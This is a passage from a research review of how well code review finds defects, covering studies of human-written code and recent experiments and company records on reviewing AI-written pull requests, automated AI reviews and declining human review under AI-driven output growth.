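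A simpler comparison of components gives a different result for Qt. In version 5.0.0, 18% of the fully reviewed components had defects after release, against 23% of the others, and the difference in defects was not statistically significant. In version 5.1.0, the shares were 11% and 35%, and the difference was significant, although the model found no effect of coverage in that release. The results may differ partly because poorly covered components differed in other ways, which only the model takes into account. Full review did not prevent all defects. Of the 254 components in Qt 5.0.0 that had defects after release, 222 had no unreviewed changes.

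McIntosh and colleagues next asked whether those reviews had been superficial. Among fully reviewed components, approving changes without comments from anyone but the author was associated with more defects in all three releases that had enough data. Approval at more than 200 lines an hour was associated with more defects in one release, and approval by the author alone in another. They measured speed from when the author submitted a change to when it was approved. This measure detects only the most blatant haste, because a reviewer who ignores a change for two days and then approves it in a minute appears slow.

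McIntosh and colleagues estimate that poor review participation is associated with up to five additional defects, but the direction of this effect is more trustworthy than its size. Their model often predicts a fraction of a defect, and they rounded every positive fraction up, so a component "expected to contain at least one" defect may have a prediction of 0.1.

Approval without discussion may also be a sign of neglect. In several Qt components that existed only to support an older version of the toolkit, more than 90% of changes went in without discussion, perhaps because the team was focused on newer features. Such components could accumulate defects for many reasons besides reviewers not reading the changes.

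Companies that trace defects back to their causes also find poor reviews behind many of them. *Systematic Improvement of Technical Reviews in Large-Scale Systems Development*, by Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, started from an analysis that identified deficient reviews as a factor in 66% of the defects it covered. Some reviews never took place, some covered only part of the work, and some reviewers had not prepared. Hindsight probably raises that percentage, since it is easy to decide after a failure that a better review would have prevented it.

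### Large changes and unfamiliar code at Microsoft

For *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird asked seven Microsoft developers to rate the usefulness of review comments on their own recent changes. The developers rated 69% of 145 comments as useful or somewhat useful. The researchers then labelled another 844 comments by hand, trained a program to recognise useful ones, and ran it on 1.5 million comments from five projects. One of the program's main clues was whether the developer who wrote the change had later edited the code near the comment.

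The share of useful comments fell as the number of files in a change rose, but that alone is weak evidence about how many defects reviewers missed. The number of useful comments is more informative. According to slides by Czerwonka, an engineering manager at Microsoft, it grew until a change had 25 to 30 files, stayed level until about 55 to 65, and then declined. A lower density of defects can explain why large changes have fewer finds per line, but it can't easily explain why a change of 80 files gets fewer useful comments in total than one of 40. Unless the largest changes were mostly mechanical, such as renaming something everywhere, reviewers were probably giving up on parts of them. This is better evidence against very large reviews than the Cisco figures, although here the problem appears at dozens of files rather than 400 lines.

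Familiarity with the code made a large difference. The slides from the same research report that reviewers with experience of the changed file did better than those without it. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that code authors found only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had no experience of that part of the codebase. The share rose to about 67% by the reviewer's third review of the same part, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average.

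Some of this improvement is unrelated to finding defects. The developers Bosu and colleagues interviewed did not consider a comment useful if the reviewer was only asking how the code worked, and newcomers presumably ask that more often. A reviewer could reach 67% by asking fewer questions while overlooking as many defects as before. The percentage also leaves out missed defects, because they produce no comments.

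However, studies that used other measures reached similar conclusions. *Modern Code Review Performance and Human Factors* describes research on more than 100,000 reviews in open-source projects, including Apache and the Linux kernel, which found that expertise in the relevant part of the system was a good indicator of how well a review went. In *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, McIntosh extended the work on Qt, VTK and ITK and linked reviewers' expertise to defects after release. Mozilla's records add little, because in the largest datasets a reviewer's experience with a module was too closely correlated with overall experience for Kononenko and colleagues to separate the two.

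Familiarity therefore very likely helps, though nobody has measured how much it raises the detection rate. The fast learning at Microsoft is encouraging for a reviewer who will see the same files again, but it is little help to someone who has to judge an entire unfamiliar codebase once.

### Whether code review finds bugs

Some people who have studied code reviews closely doubt that they are a good way to find bugs. Czerwonka and colleagues report that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned maintainability. Greiler told Communications of the ACM that very few of the comments her team studied had anything to do with bugs. The title of Czerwonka's paper, "Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs", overstates its argument, which is that reviews "often do not find functionality issues that should block a code submission" and take a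 lot of time. Developers spent about six hours a week on reviews, and a change typically waited about a day for approval.

Mäntylä and Lassenius's observations are often cited as evidence that code review mostly finds maintainability problems. One of them sat in on nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering software and recorded the discussions. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the findings were maintainability problems, as were 85% of the findings in their student reviews. But the company's developers had tried out their features before the review, and the students had run automated tests. Testing removes faults in behaviour but not bad names or tangled structure, so most of the problems left for reviewers to find were already maintainability problems.

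Mäntylä and Lassenius regard maintainability problems as worth finding, and did not conclude that review was failing. They cite an experiment with two programs that did the same job, one with worse-structured code than the other. Developers took 28% longer to add features to the worse-structured program and 36% longer to fix its errors.

Defenders of review use a different measure, the share of all known defects that reviews remove. In *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, Jones (1996) recommends a version that covers reviews, inspections and tests, and reports that many leading companies had used it since the 1960s. Defenders most often quote a figure of 60%, which Mäntylä and Lassenius attribute to Boehm and Basili. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post replying to Czerwonka and colleagues, cites a 2003 book by Boehm, Turner and others for the claim that review finds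 an additional 60% of defects for 15% more time.

The post's main objection is that the share of comments that concern defects does not measure the detection rate. This is correct, and the two sides' figures can describe the same review. If a change has ten defects and the reviewers write 40 comments, six of which each identify a different defect, then 15% of the comments concern defects and the detection rate is 60%.

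The post also overstates how many reviews would have found a defect, putting the share at more than half when each review has four comments. If each comment independently has a 15% chance of concerning a defect, 48% of reviews would include such a comment. The share would be lower if these comments cluster in a few bad changes. Czerwonka and colleagues were also counting possible defects, not confirmed ones.

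The 60% detection rate that the defenders cite also has a weakness, because it probably comes from formal inspections. In those, people had time to prepare and their purpose was to find defects. Microsoft's reviewers fitted reviews between other tasks and had several purposes at once. Reviews like theirs could have a low detection rate even if formal inspections have a high one.

Much of the disagreement is about cost. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) found universal agreement that inspections were effective but considerable uncertainty about their economics. Twenty years later, Czerwonka and colleagues made a similar complaint about lightweight review. Reviews clearly find bugs, since even 15% of comments is a large number at a company where more than 50,000 people use the review tool, but Mozilla's records suggest that they also miss many. To learn its detection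 rate, a team would have to log both the defects that reviewers caught and those that surfaced later in the same changes, as the developers in Kemerer and Paulk's data did for their own programs.

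## Experiments on reviewing machine-written code

The rate at which reviewers find defects in human-written code applies to machine-written code only if the machine's mistakes are about as easy to find. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether they are. Most of their experiments record where reviewers look or what they accept, which is easier to measure than the share of defects they find.

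### How the defects differ

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. The human samples were functions from over 17,000 GitHub projects. The researchers generated machine-written counterparts by prompting ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder with the description from each function. They then checked the code with static analysis tools, which search for suspicious patterns without running it.

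The models' code was simpler and more repetitive than the human developers' code, and almost seven lines shorter per sample on average. It contained more unused code, leftover debugging code and mistakes in assigning variables, while the human code had more intricate control flow and more often handled errors badly. The models produced about 4,000 fewer defective samples than the humans in Python, but about 22,000 more in Java. They produced more vulnerable samples in both languages, by about 5,000 in Python and 18,000 in Java. They also made more high-risk mistakes, such as writing passwords into the code or letting an attacker's input run as a command.

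These figures are counts of tool warnings, and nobody confirmed that the code misbehaved. One rule flags any function with too many branches, which Cotroneo and colleagues class as an algorithm defect, so complex human code gets warnings even when it works. The models also wrote each function from a short description, without seeing the project it belonged to. Coding agents can read the whole project and may make different mistakes.

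The comparison also covers the problems that reviewers least need to find, because a team can run the same tools before anyone reads the code. Reviewers then need to look for what the tools miss, such as a tidy function that does the wrong thing.

### Whether tidy code hides its defects

The software engineering researcher Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (May 2026) that faults are harder to see in machine-written code than in human code. People make mistakes for reasons such as inattention, overconfidence and overload, and a second person who thinks differently has a fair chance of noticing them. A model builds its output from likely continuations, so its faulty code looks as plausible as its correct code. Reviewers would then lose a cue they may use with human code, where a muddled passage can be a sign that the author was confused.

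This argument is reasonable, but Spinellis offers no measurements for it, and some evidence counts against it. Defects in human-written code can also look plausible, like the faulty loop that all of Dunsmore's students missed. Machine-written code, meanwhile, is not always polished. Cotroneo and colleagues found unused code and leftover debugging in it, which should make a reviewer suspicious, although newer models may leave less of both.

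Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter*, gave 173 programmers AI-written JavaScript solutions to a programming problem, some with explanatory comments and some without. They measured adoption by how closely each programmer's submitted code resembled the AI's. The comments significantly affected adoption, regardless of the programmer's expertise.

Comments do not change what a program does, so surface features evidently influence whether people use machine-written code. But comments can help someone understand a sound solution, so more adoption does not necessarily mean more wrong approvals. To test properly whether tidiness makes reviewers miss defects, researchers would have to put the same defect into tidy and untidy versions of the same code and compare how many reviewers find it.

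### Telling reviewers that a machine wrote the code

Reviewers may also read code differently when they know where it came from. Researchers can test this by showing everyone the same code and varying what they say about its origin.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java programs containing code by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Participants had 20 minutes to check and repair each one. The researchers had chosen prompts that caused Copilot to make mistakes. In a zoo management program, for example, the code that created a lion gave it feathers. The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code, and the others often did not realise this. The informed group did better at checking and repairing the code, searched more and reported a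 higher mental workload.

Everyone could use Copilot during the task, and the informed group used it more, so some of their advantage may have come from extra help with repairs. Each group had only 14 people. Both groups knew that their job was to check the code, so the experiment shows how the information affects people who are already looking for faults. It may have a larger effect on reviewers who would otherwise skim.

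In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues used only human-written code from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and Copilot. They labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, and each of these passages had the label for only some participants. Thirty-two practitioners reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

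Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The label added about five seconds on a six-line passage that took 15 seconds on average, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line passage. But the jumps their eyes made between resting points stayed the same length. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of close reading, and conclude that participants spent more time without being more thorough, although many said they had been.

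That conclusion depends on a debatable measure, because someone who reads every line twice makes jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once, but has been more thorough in the ordinary sense. Khojah and colleagues cite a study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. In their own experiment, they put faults into all four files but chose not to score who found them, so the results cannot show whether the extra seconds helped. The label also displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, which participants would do whether or not they distrusted AI.

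Interviews after the sessions suggest that the label affected people in different ways. Twelve of the 32 said they had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and checked style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. One test manager paid little attention to labelled code unless there was time to spare. Opposing effects like these could cancel out in an average.

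In the largest of these trials, 385 participants reviewed a change and accepted or rejected a proposed revision of it (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*). The revision was correct or incorrect, the code was simple or complex, and a label named a person or an AI as the source. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no sign that it changed the effect of complexity.

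Older experiments that labeled code as machine-written found small or indirect effects. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students accepted slightly fewer changes when the label named a machine. The supposed machine author was an automated repair tool from before language models. In another experiment, by Bertram and colleagues, reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests when they believed a machine had written it.

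Developers say they are warier of code labelled as AI-written. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 65% reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human ones. If they couldn't resolve a doubt in time, 44% would block approval of an AI pull request, compared with 19% for a human one. Another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026), found that for all eight types of change, reviewers were less willing to accept, without further explanation, AI changes that had passed automated tests. The paper treats the difference as an upper bound because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation.

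Longer looks at the code and reports of greater caution are both weak evidence of how well people actually review. The trial by Singh and colleagues is more informative because each revision had a known right answer. Its results give more reason to worry about the code's complexity than about whether reviewers know that an AI wrote it. A large machine-written change is likely to be complex whether or not it is labelled as AI-written.

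### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and to check less as a result. People make errors of commission when they accept a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the system didn't point it out. The bias could affect code review both when a machine has written the code and when a machine helps to review it.

Spinellis cites evidence of this bias from other fields in which people rely on automation, but the evidence from programming is more limited. Researchers at Saarland University (2025) compared pairs of human programmers with programmers who worked with an AI assistant, and found that those with the assistant were more likely to accept suggestions without evaluating them critically. This is evidence of less checking, but accepting a suggestion is a mistake only if the suggestion is wrong. An experiment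 by Perry and colleagues, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, examined the resulting code and found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure programs and were more confident that their programs were secure.

In both experiments, the people who trusted AI too much were writing code and had a task to finish. Researchers have not shown that an AI label makes reviewers less careful. If reviewers trusted a machine more than a person, those who saw the AI label in Singh and colleagues' trial should have accepted more incorrect revisions, but there was no good evidence that they did.

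Spinellis also points out that someone who doesn't understand a program usually fails when trying to change it, but can approve a change while wrongly believing they understand it. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they can explain everyday devices, and Spinellis suggests that the same may be true of code. The professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment also overestimated how many defects they had found. But humans wrote all the code in that experiment, so it doesn't show that machine-written code makes overconfidence worse.

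Spinellis also infers that junior programmers are at greater risk, but this inference has less support. In Basili and Selby's experiment, experience correlated only weakly with the number of defects found, and in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the effect of comments did not depend on expertise.

### Maintainers' verdicts on AI pull requests

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which experienced reviewers judged AI-written changes without knowing who wrote them. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives the description of an issue and writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests. METR wanted to know how many of the passing patches would also satisfy a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code.

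Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI pull requests for 95 issues. Two were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one was from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one was from the testing tool pytest. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They came from five models, the oldest released in mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, without knowing which patches were human and which were AI. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, giving poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the issue as the main reason for a request. They couldn't run the projects' automated checks, but METR told them that the patches had passed tests.

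The maintainers' acceptance rates for AI patches were between a third and a half of the test pass rates, counting every patch that failed the tests as rejected. But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, to compare AI patches with human patches that the projects had once accepted. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

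The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches and requested changes to about 15, although the original reviewers had approved all of them. If all 47 were sound, the false alarm rate was 32%. That figure probably exaggerates how inconsistent the maintainers were, because a project's standards can rise over the years and reviewers without automated checks have reason to be cautious. The original reviewers may also have missed real faults in some of the patches. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so most of the disagreement was probably about minor changes. Even so, a single request for changes from an expert is weak evidence that a patch is defective.

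The adjustment is also imprecise. With only 47 human patches, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's test-passing patches, dividing by 68% would give an adjusted rate of 50%, but using the ends of the interval would give 63% and 43%. METR did not include this uncertainty in its error bars.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that the maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. If they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, an acceptance rate of 34% means that only 41% of the patches are good:

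0.68 × 0.41 + 0.10 × 0.59 ≈ 0.34

Patches known to be good can only be used to measure wrong rejections. To measure wrong approvals, METR would have needed patches known to be bad. The closest it had were the 31 patches that failed the tests, which covered 27 issues. The maintainers approved a failing patch for only one of those issues. METR thinks the tests rejected a valid patch in that case, but it could equally be a wrong approval. The result is encouraging either way, though faults that make a patch fail its tests are probably easier to see than faults that don't.

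The maintainers rejected some test-passing patches because the patches didn't fix the issue or broke something else. If the maintainers were right, reading the code revealed defects that the tests had missed. However, nobody checked their judgements independently, so the study doesn't give a detection rate. The patches were also small, with the human fixes in the sample changing about 17 lines on average. METR warns against using its figures to compare AI with human developers, because the agents had one attempt without feedback while the human patches were finished versions.

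### When reviewers get a machine's review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano and colleagues tested how an AI tool's comments on code affect the people who review it afterwards. Twenty-nine developers wrote 72 reviews of short Java and Python programs, to which the researchers had added 48 issues, mostly maintainability problems. A third of the reviews started from scratch and a third from a review by GPT-4. The rest started from a review the researchers had written, which listed every added issue and was presented as the work of an AI.

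| | No machine review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of added issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Minutes per review (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines with comments, over all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments reported more issues but found no more of the ones the researchers had added. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the extra issues from GPT-4 averaged 1.6, while the added issues averaged 2.2. GPT-4 missed some serious faults, including a function that used base 8 instead of 16 to convert numbers to hexadecimal.

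GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the added issues on average. If people had searched as well as they did without help, and if their finds had been independent of GPT-4's, together they would have found about 71%:

1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.42) = 0.71

Reviewers who had GPT-4's review found 50% of the defects, so GPT-4's finds had replaced some of their own instead of adding to them. Tufano and colleagues conclude that these reviewers concentrated on the places GPT-4 had marked. The number of different lines that reviewers commented on supports this, falling from 484 without GPT-4's review to 371 with it. In one Java program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three reviewers with GPT-4's comments raised three.

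Shared blind spots could also produce the 50%, if GPT-4 found only the easy issues that people would have found anyway. Reviewers did keep looking, adding nearly five issues of their own per review to the roughly seven they kept from GPT-4. Both explanations are probably partly right.

With only 24 reviews per condition, the experiment was also too small to rule out a real benefit or harm from GPT-4's review. In the statistical model that Tufano and colleagues fitted, GPT-4's review left the odds of finding an added issue almost exactly unchanged, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about double.

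The results for time are similarly uncertain, because the differences weren't statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 measurements. Still, there was no sign of time being saved. Even reviewers with the complete review took longer than those with no help, probably because they had to read each comment and check it against the code. Average closing times were also longer in an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests with automated comments, summarised in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off* (2026).

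The experiment mainly provides evidence of automation bias by omission, since reviewers paid less attention to places that the machine had not marked. It provides less evidence about bias by commission. Reviewers kept 89% of GPT-4's issues on average, but the researchers didn't plant false comments among them, so the experiment didn't test how readily these developers would accept a convincing mistake.

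Existing review comments can also direct attention usefully. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, with 85 participants, in which an existing comment helped people find certain types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. This suggests that a machine's review could help if it mentioned the kinds of fault that people forget to look for. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the machine's review only after the person has finished reading the code, which would keep it from steering the person's own search, but their experiment didn't test that order.

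Tools newer than GPT-4 still give reviewers incomplete lists. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested eight AI review agents on 584 pull requests that each contained a known defect, and the strongest found about a third of the defects. A reviewer who checks only the code that such a tool flags will therefore miss most of the defects in changes like these. The result isn't comparable with GPT-4's 42%, because the GPT-4 experiment used shorter programs and mostly maintainability problems.

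### Machine-written changes of thousands of lines

No published experiment appears to have measured what share of defects people find in machine-written changes of thousands of lines. The longest program in Tufano and colleagues' experiment had 528 lines and wasn't machine-written, while the files in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking study had about 77 lines. The closest work on larger changes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, is by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, who worked with 17 practitioners to design a way of reviewing machine-written changes that span several files but didn't measure how well people found defects.

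An experiment that did so could have coding agents and human developers each complete the same real tasks in existing codebases, producing changes of around 3,000 lines. The defects should be ones they introduce naturally, because the question is whether a machine's own mistakes are harder to see. The researchers would then need as complete a list of those defects as possible, compiled from extensive tests, review by experts with no time limit, and several months of use. They could check how complete the list is by secretly adding a few defects before the search and counting how many it found.

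The reviewers would be professionals who had a fixed amount of time and did not know who had written each change. Some changes would have to be free of known defects, so that the researchers could also count false alarms. Software would log which parts of the code each reviewer opened, to separate defects that reviewers overlooked from defects in code they never reached. To test whether tidy code makes defects harder to find, the researchers could have a model rewrite the names, comments and layout of some human changes without altering how the code behaves, so that reviewers would see human mistakes in a machine's style.

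Such an experiment would be expensive. At 200 lines an hour, one review of a 3,000-line change takes 15 hours. Suppose one group reviews human code and another reviews machine-written code. To reliably detect a fall in the detection rate from 50% to 40%, each group would need about 390 chances to find a defect, or 39 reviews if each change contains ten defects. The two groups together would need 78 reviews, which is 1,170 hours of reading. The true number would be higher, because a reviewer who finds one defect in a change is more likely to find the others. Compiling the list of defects would add to the cost. A large software company could afford this, but it is a lot for a university research group.

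## Records from projects where AI writes much of the code

Records from projects that use AI show how many changes a person reviewed, whether the reviewer wrote anything, and how often developers later undid a change. Like the older project records, they don't give a detection rate. The most detailed records come from a company where the number of pull requests tripled as developers adopted AI, and human review did not keep pace.

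### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces what followed, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

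Developers reached the target after ten months. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The number of active developers also grew, so the company's total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1. The share it labelled as AI-authored rose from almost none to about 90%. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

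The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. In the other human reviews, the reviewer approved the change without writing anything.

The total number of pull requests grew so much that these percentages don't show how the amount of reviewing changed. The table below applies them to 100 pull requests in early 2025 and to the 310 that the company would have had in the same length of time by April 2026. It assumes that the percentages and the totals refer to the same months, which is only roughly true.

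| Human review | Earlier share | Later share | Earlier number | Later number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers left written comments on 26 more pull requests than before, so they were not doing less work, but the total number of pull requests rose by 210 and the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

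A person may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and an AI reviewer may already have raised everything the person would have said. However, if people had a fixed amount of time for close reading, the number of reviews with comments would probably stay steady, as it did at three a month. In open-source records, McIntosh and colleagues also found that approval without discussion was associated with more defects after release.

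Changes became larger as well as more numerous. After the announcement, the median pull request had 66 lines if AI-authored and 41 if not. Most changes were therefore still well below the maximum of 200 to 400 lines that code review guides recommend. But each developer changed about 2.4 times as many lines a month as before. The numbers of developers and reviewers had grown in similar proportions, so each reviewer would also have had to read about 2.4 times as many lines to cover everything.

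Reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient with code because a machine wrote it. He and colleagues compared AI-authored changes with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found both equally likely to get a human review. The AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. Human review therefore became rarer for pull requests in general. Some of this decline was deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval.

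That choice let waiting times across the company recover because fewer changes went through close review, but it did not make close review any faster. Among pull requests that received written human comments, the minimum time to complete the slowest tenth was 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at the peak, and still about 73 hours in 2026.

### Whether more defects got through

None of the company's main quality measures clearly worsened. Developers merged 91% of pull requests at first and 85% later, a change He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. AI-authored changes were merged as often as other changes. But the merge rate measures reviewers' decisions, so it provides little evidence about defects. If reviewers became more lenient, the rate could hold steady even as more faulty code got in.

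Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge. A revert undoes an earlier change, often because that change caused trouble. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly at the company. This is evidence against a collapse in quality, since a company that had begun merging large amounts of broken code would probably have had to undo more of it.

A moderate fall in the detection rate would barely affect the number of reverts. Suppose that 1,000 pull requests contain 200 defects, and that one in ten of the defects that reviewers miss leads to a revert. If the detection rate fell from 50% to 40%, reviewers would miss 120 defects instead of 100, but reverts would rise only from 10 to 12. If developers also became slightly more likely to repair faulty code instead of removing it, that would hide the increase. AI tools may encourage them to do so by making repairs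 easier.

Reverts also leave out defects that nobody has noticed yet. The share of AI-authored changes rose fastest after November 2025, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when the records ended, whereas vulnerabilities often take about four years to surface. The measure counts pull requests that undo something, but it doesn't show whether AI wrote the code they removed.

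He and colleagues therefore also checked whether authors soon had to repair their AI-authored changes. In the week after merging an AI-authored change, authors were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging any other change. They were also about five points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that they were busier in general that week. The test is rough because it ignores fixes by other people and does not show whether a fix concerned the same code.

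At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, however, each developer opened an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The additional fixes may have repaired new AI-written code, or old defects that developers finally had time for. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no records from the company's bug tracker. AI tools also write more consistent pull request titles, which makes their fixes easier to recognise and count.

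Together, these measures make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. But reviewers could still be missing noticeably more defects than before, and He and colleagues say they cannot rule out harm to quality.

### Companies where human review increased

The company was unusual in giving its developers unlimited access to AI tools, and other companies have seen much smaller changes. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard examined records from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After a company introduced coding agents, its pull requests rose by 23% on average and its lines of code by 30%.

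Human review became more demanding at these companies. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it grew by 49%, and comments per pull request grew by 35%. The share of pull requests that human reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). The share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%. If the total number of employees did not change, each reviewer had only about 8% more pull requests to handle.

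This difference in workload may explain most of the contrast with the company that He and colleagues studied. Reviewers can handle 8% more pull requests by working a little harder, but they can hardly handle twice as many. If so, pull requests at other companies will get less human review as agents write more of the code, unless those companies hire reviewers at the same pace or the code needs less checking.

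The growth in comments may also overstate how much more people were checking. AI tools wrote 23% of all review comments by March 2026. If the 35% increase includes AI comments, and AI tools had written almost none before, people were writing only about 4% more comments per pull request.

The data came from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineers' work. In an article about an earlier version of the research, Jellyfish wrote that code quality "doesn't seem to be suffering". Jellyfish has a commercial interest in companies' AI projects going well, and the near doubling in requests for corrections is some reason to doubt its claim. Reviewers may have requested more corrections because the code contained more faults, but they may also have applied stricter standards to code they trusted less.

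### Agent pull requests that no person reviews

Open-source projects publish their pull requests and reviews, so anyone can count how many changes by agents a person commented on. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only by AI agents. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

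Maintainers may have checked some of the other 84%, because Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if someone had read and approved it. The study also did not limit its sample to merged pull requests, so some of the unreviewed changes may never have entered the code.

The low rate of human review also has more to do with the projects than with how people treat agents. In repositories where the sample included pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. In the other repositories, they took part in only about 10% of the agents'. Many of those may be projects where one person directs an agent and has no colleague to review the result.

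In the shared repositories, people participated equally in reviewing agent and human pull requests, but they wrote fewer direct review comments on the agents' (0.43 per pull request, against 0.74 for human ones). On the agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed style check. Some of these instructions must have come from reading the code and finding something wrong. Including instructions and messages to other automated tools narrows the gap to 0.66 against 0.79, so reviewers may have scrutinised agents' code almost as much but reported what they found differently. But "thanks" and "looks good to me" counted as direct review, so neither total measures careful reading.

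*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a more reassuring result by calculating a rate for each project first. In the median project, nearly all merged pull requests were reviewed, whether an agent or a person had written them. Both results can be true. If one project merges 9,000 agent pull requests without review and nine others each review all 100 of theirs, then 91% of the pull requests have no review, yet the median project reviews everything. The share of all pull requests without review better measures how much unreviewed code exists, while the median shows what a typical project does.

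Projects that merged some changes without review left 69% of agents' test changes unreviewed, compared with 41% of changes that restructured code and 25% of bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. The paper interprets the variation among agents' changes as a judgement about risk, since a faulty test does not break the product directly. But when an agent writes both the code and the tests, a weak test can let through a defect that nobody then looks for, so leaving tests unreviewed may be riskier than it seems.

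Review of agents' changes was improving over the period the paper covers. Some projects have also adopted policies on AI contributions. Hora and Robbes, whose work *Who Pays the Review Cost* summarises, found such policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories, and 74% of them required human involvement. Requiring human involvement makes someone responsible for the code, but it doesn't guarantee that this person has read it closely.

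### When an AI agent reviews first

AI agents are also changing what human reviewers do. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects between May 2022 and February 2026. Each project had moved from human review to review that included language models and then agents. The study examined who reviewed the code, some of which was still written by people.

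When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents usually took over the inspection. In 75% to 95% of these pull requests, an agent posted a summary of the change and a person responded with one short comment. One person wrote "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. A reviewer who works this way is judging whether the agent's account is plausible, and will probably miss whatever it leaves out. The experiment with GPT-4's reviews gives some support for this concern, because participants concentrated on the places GPT-4 had marked.

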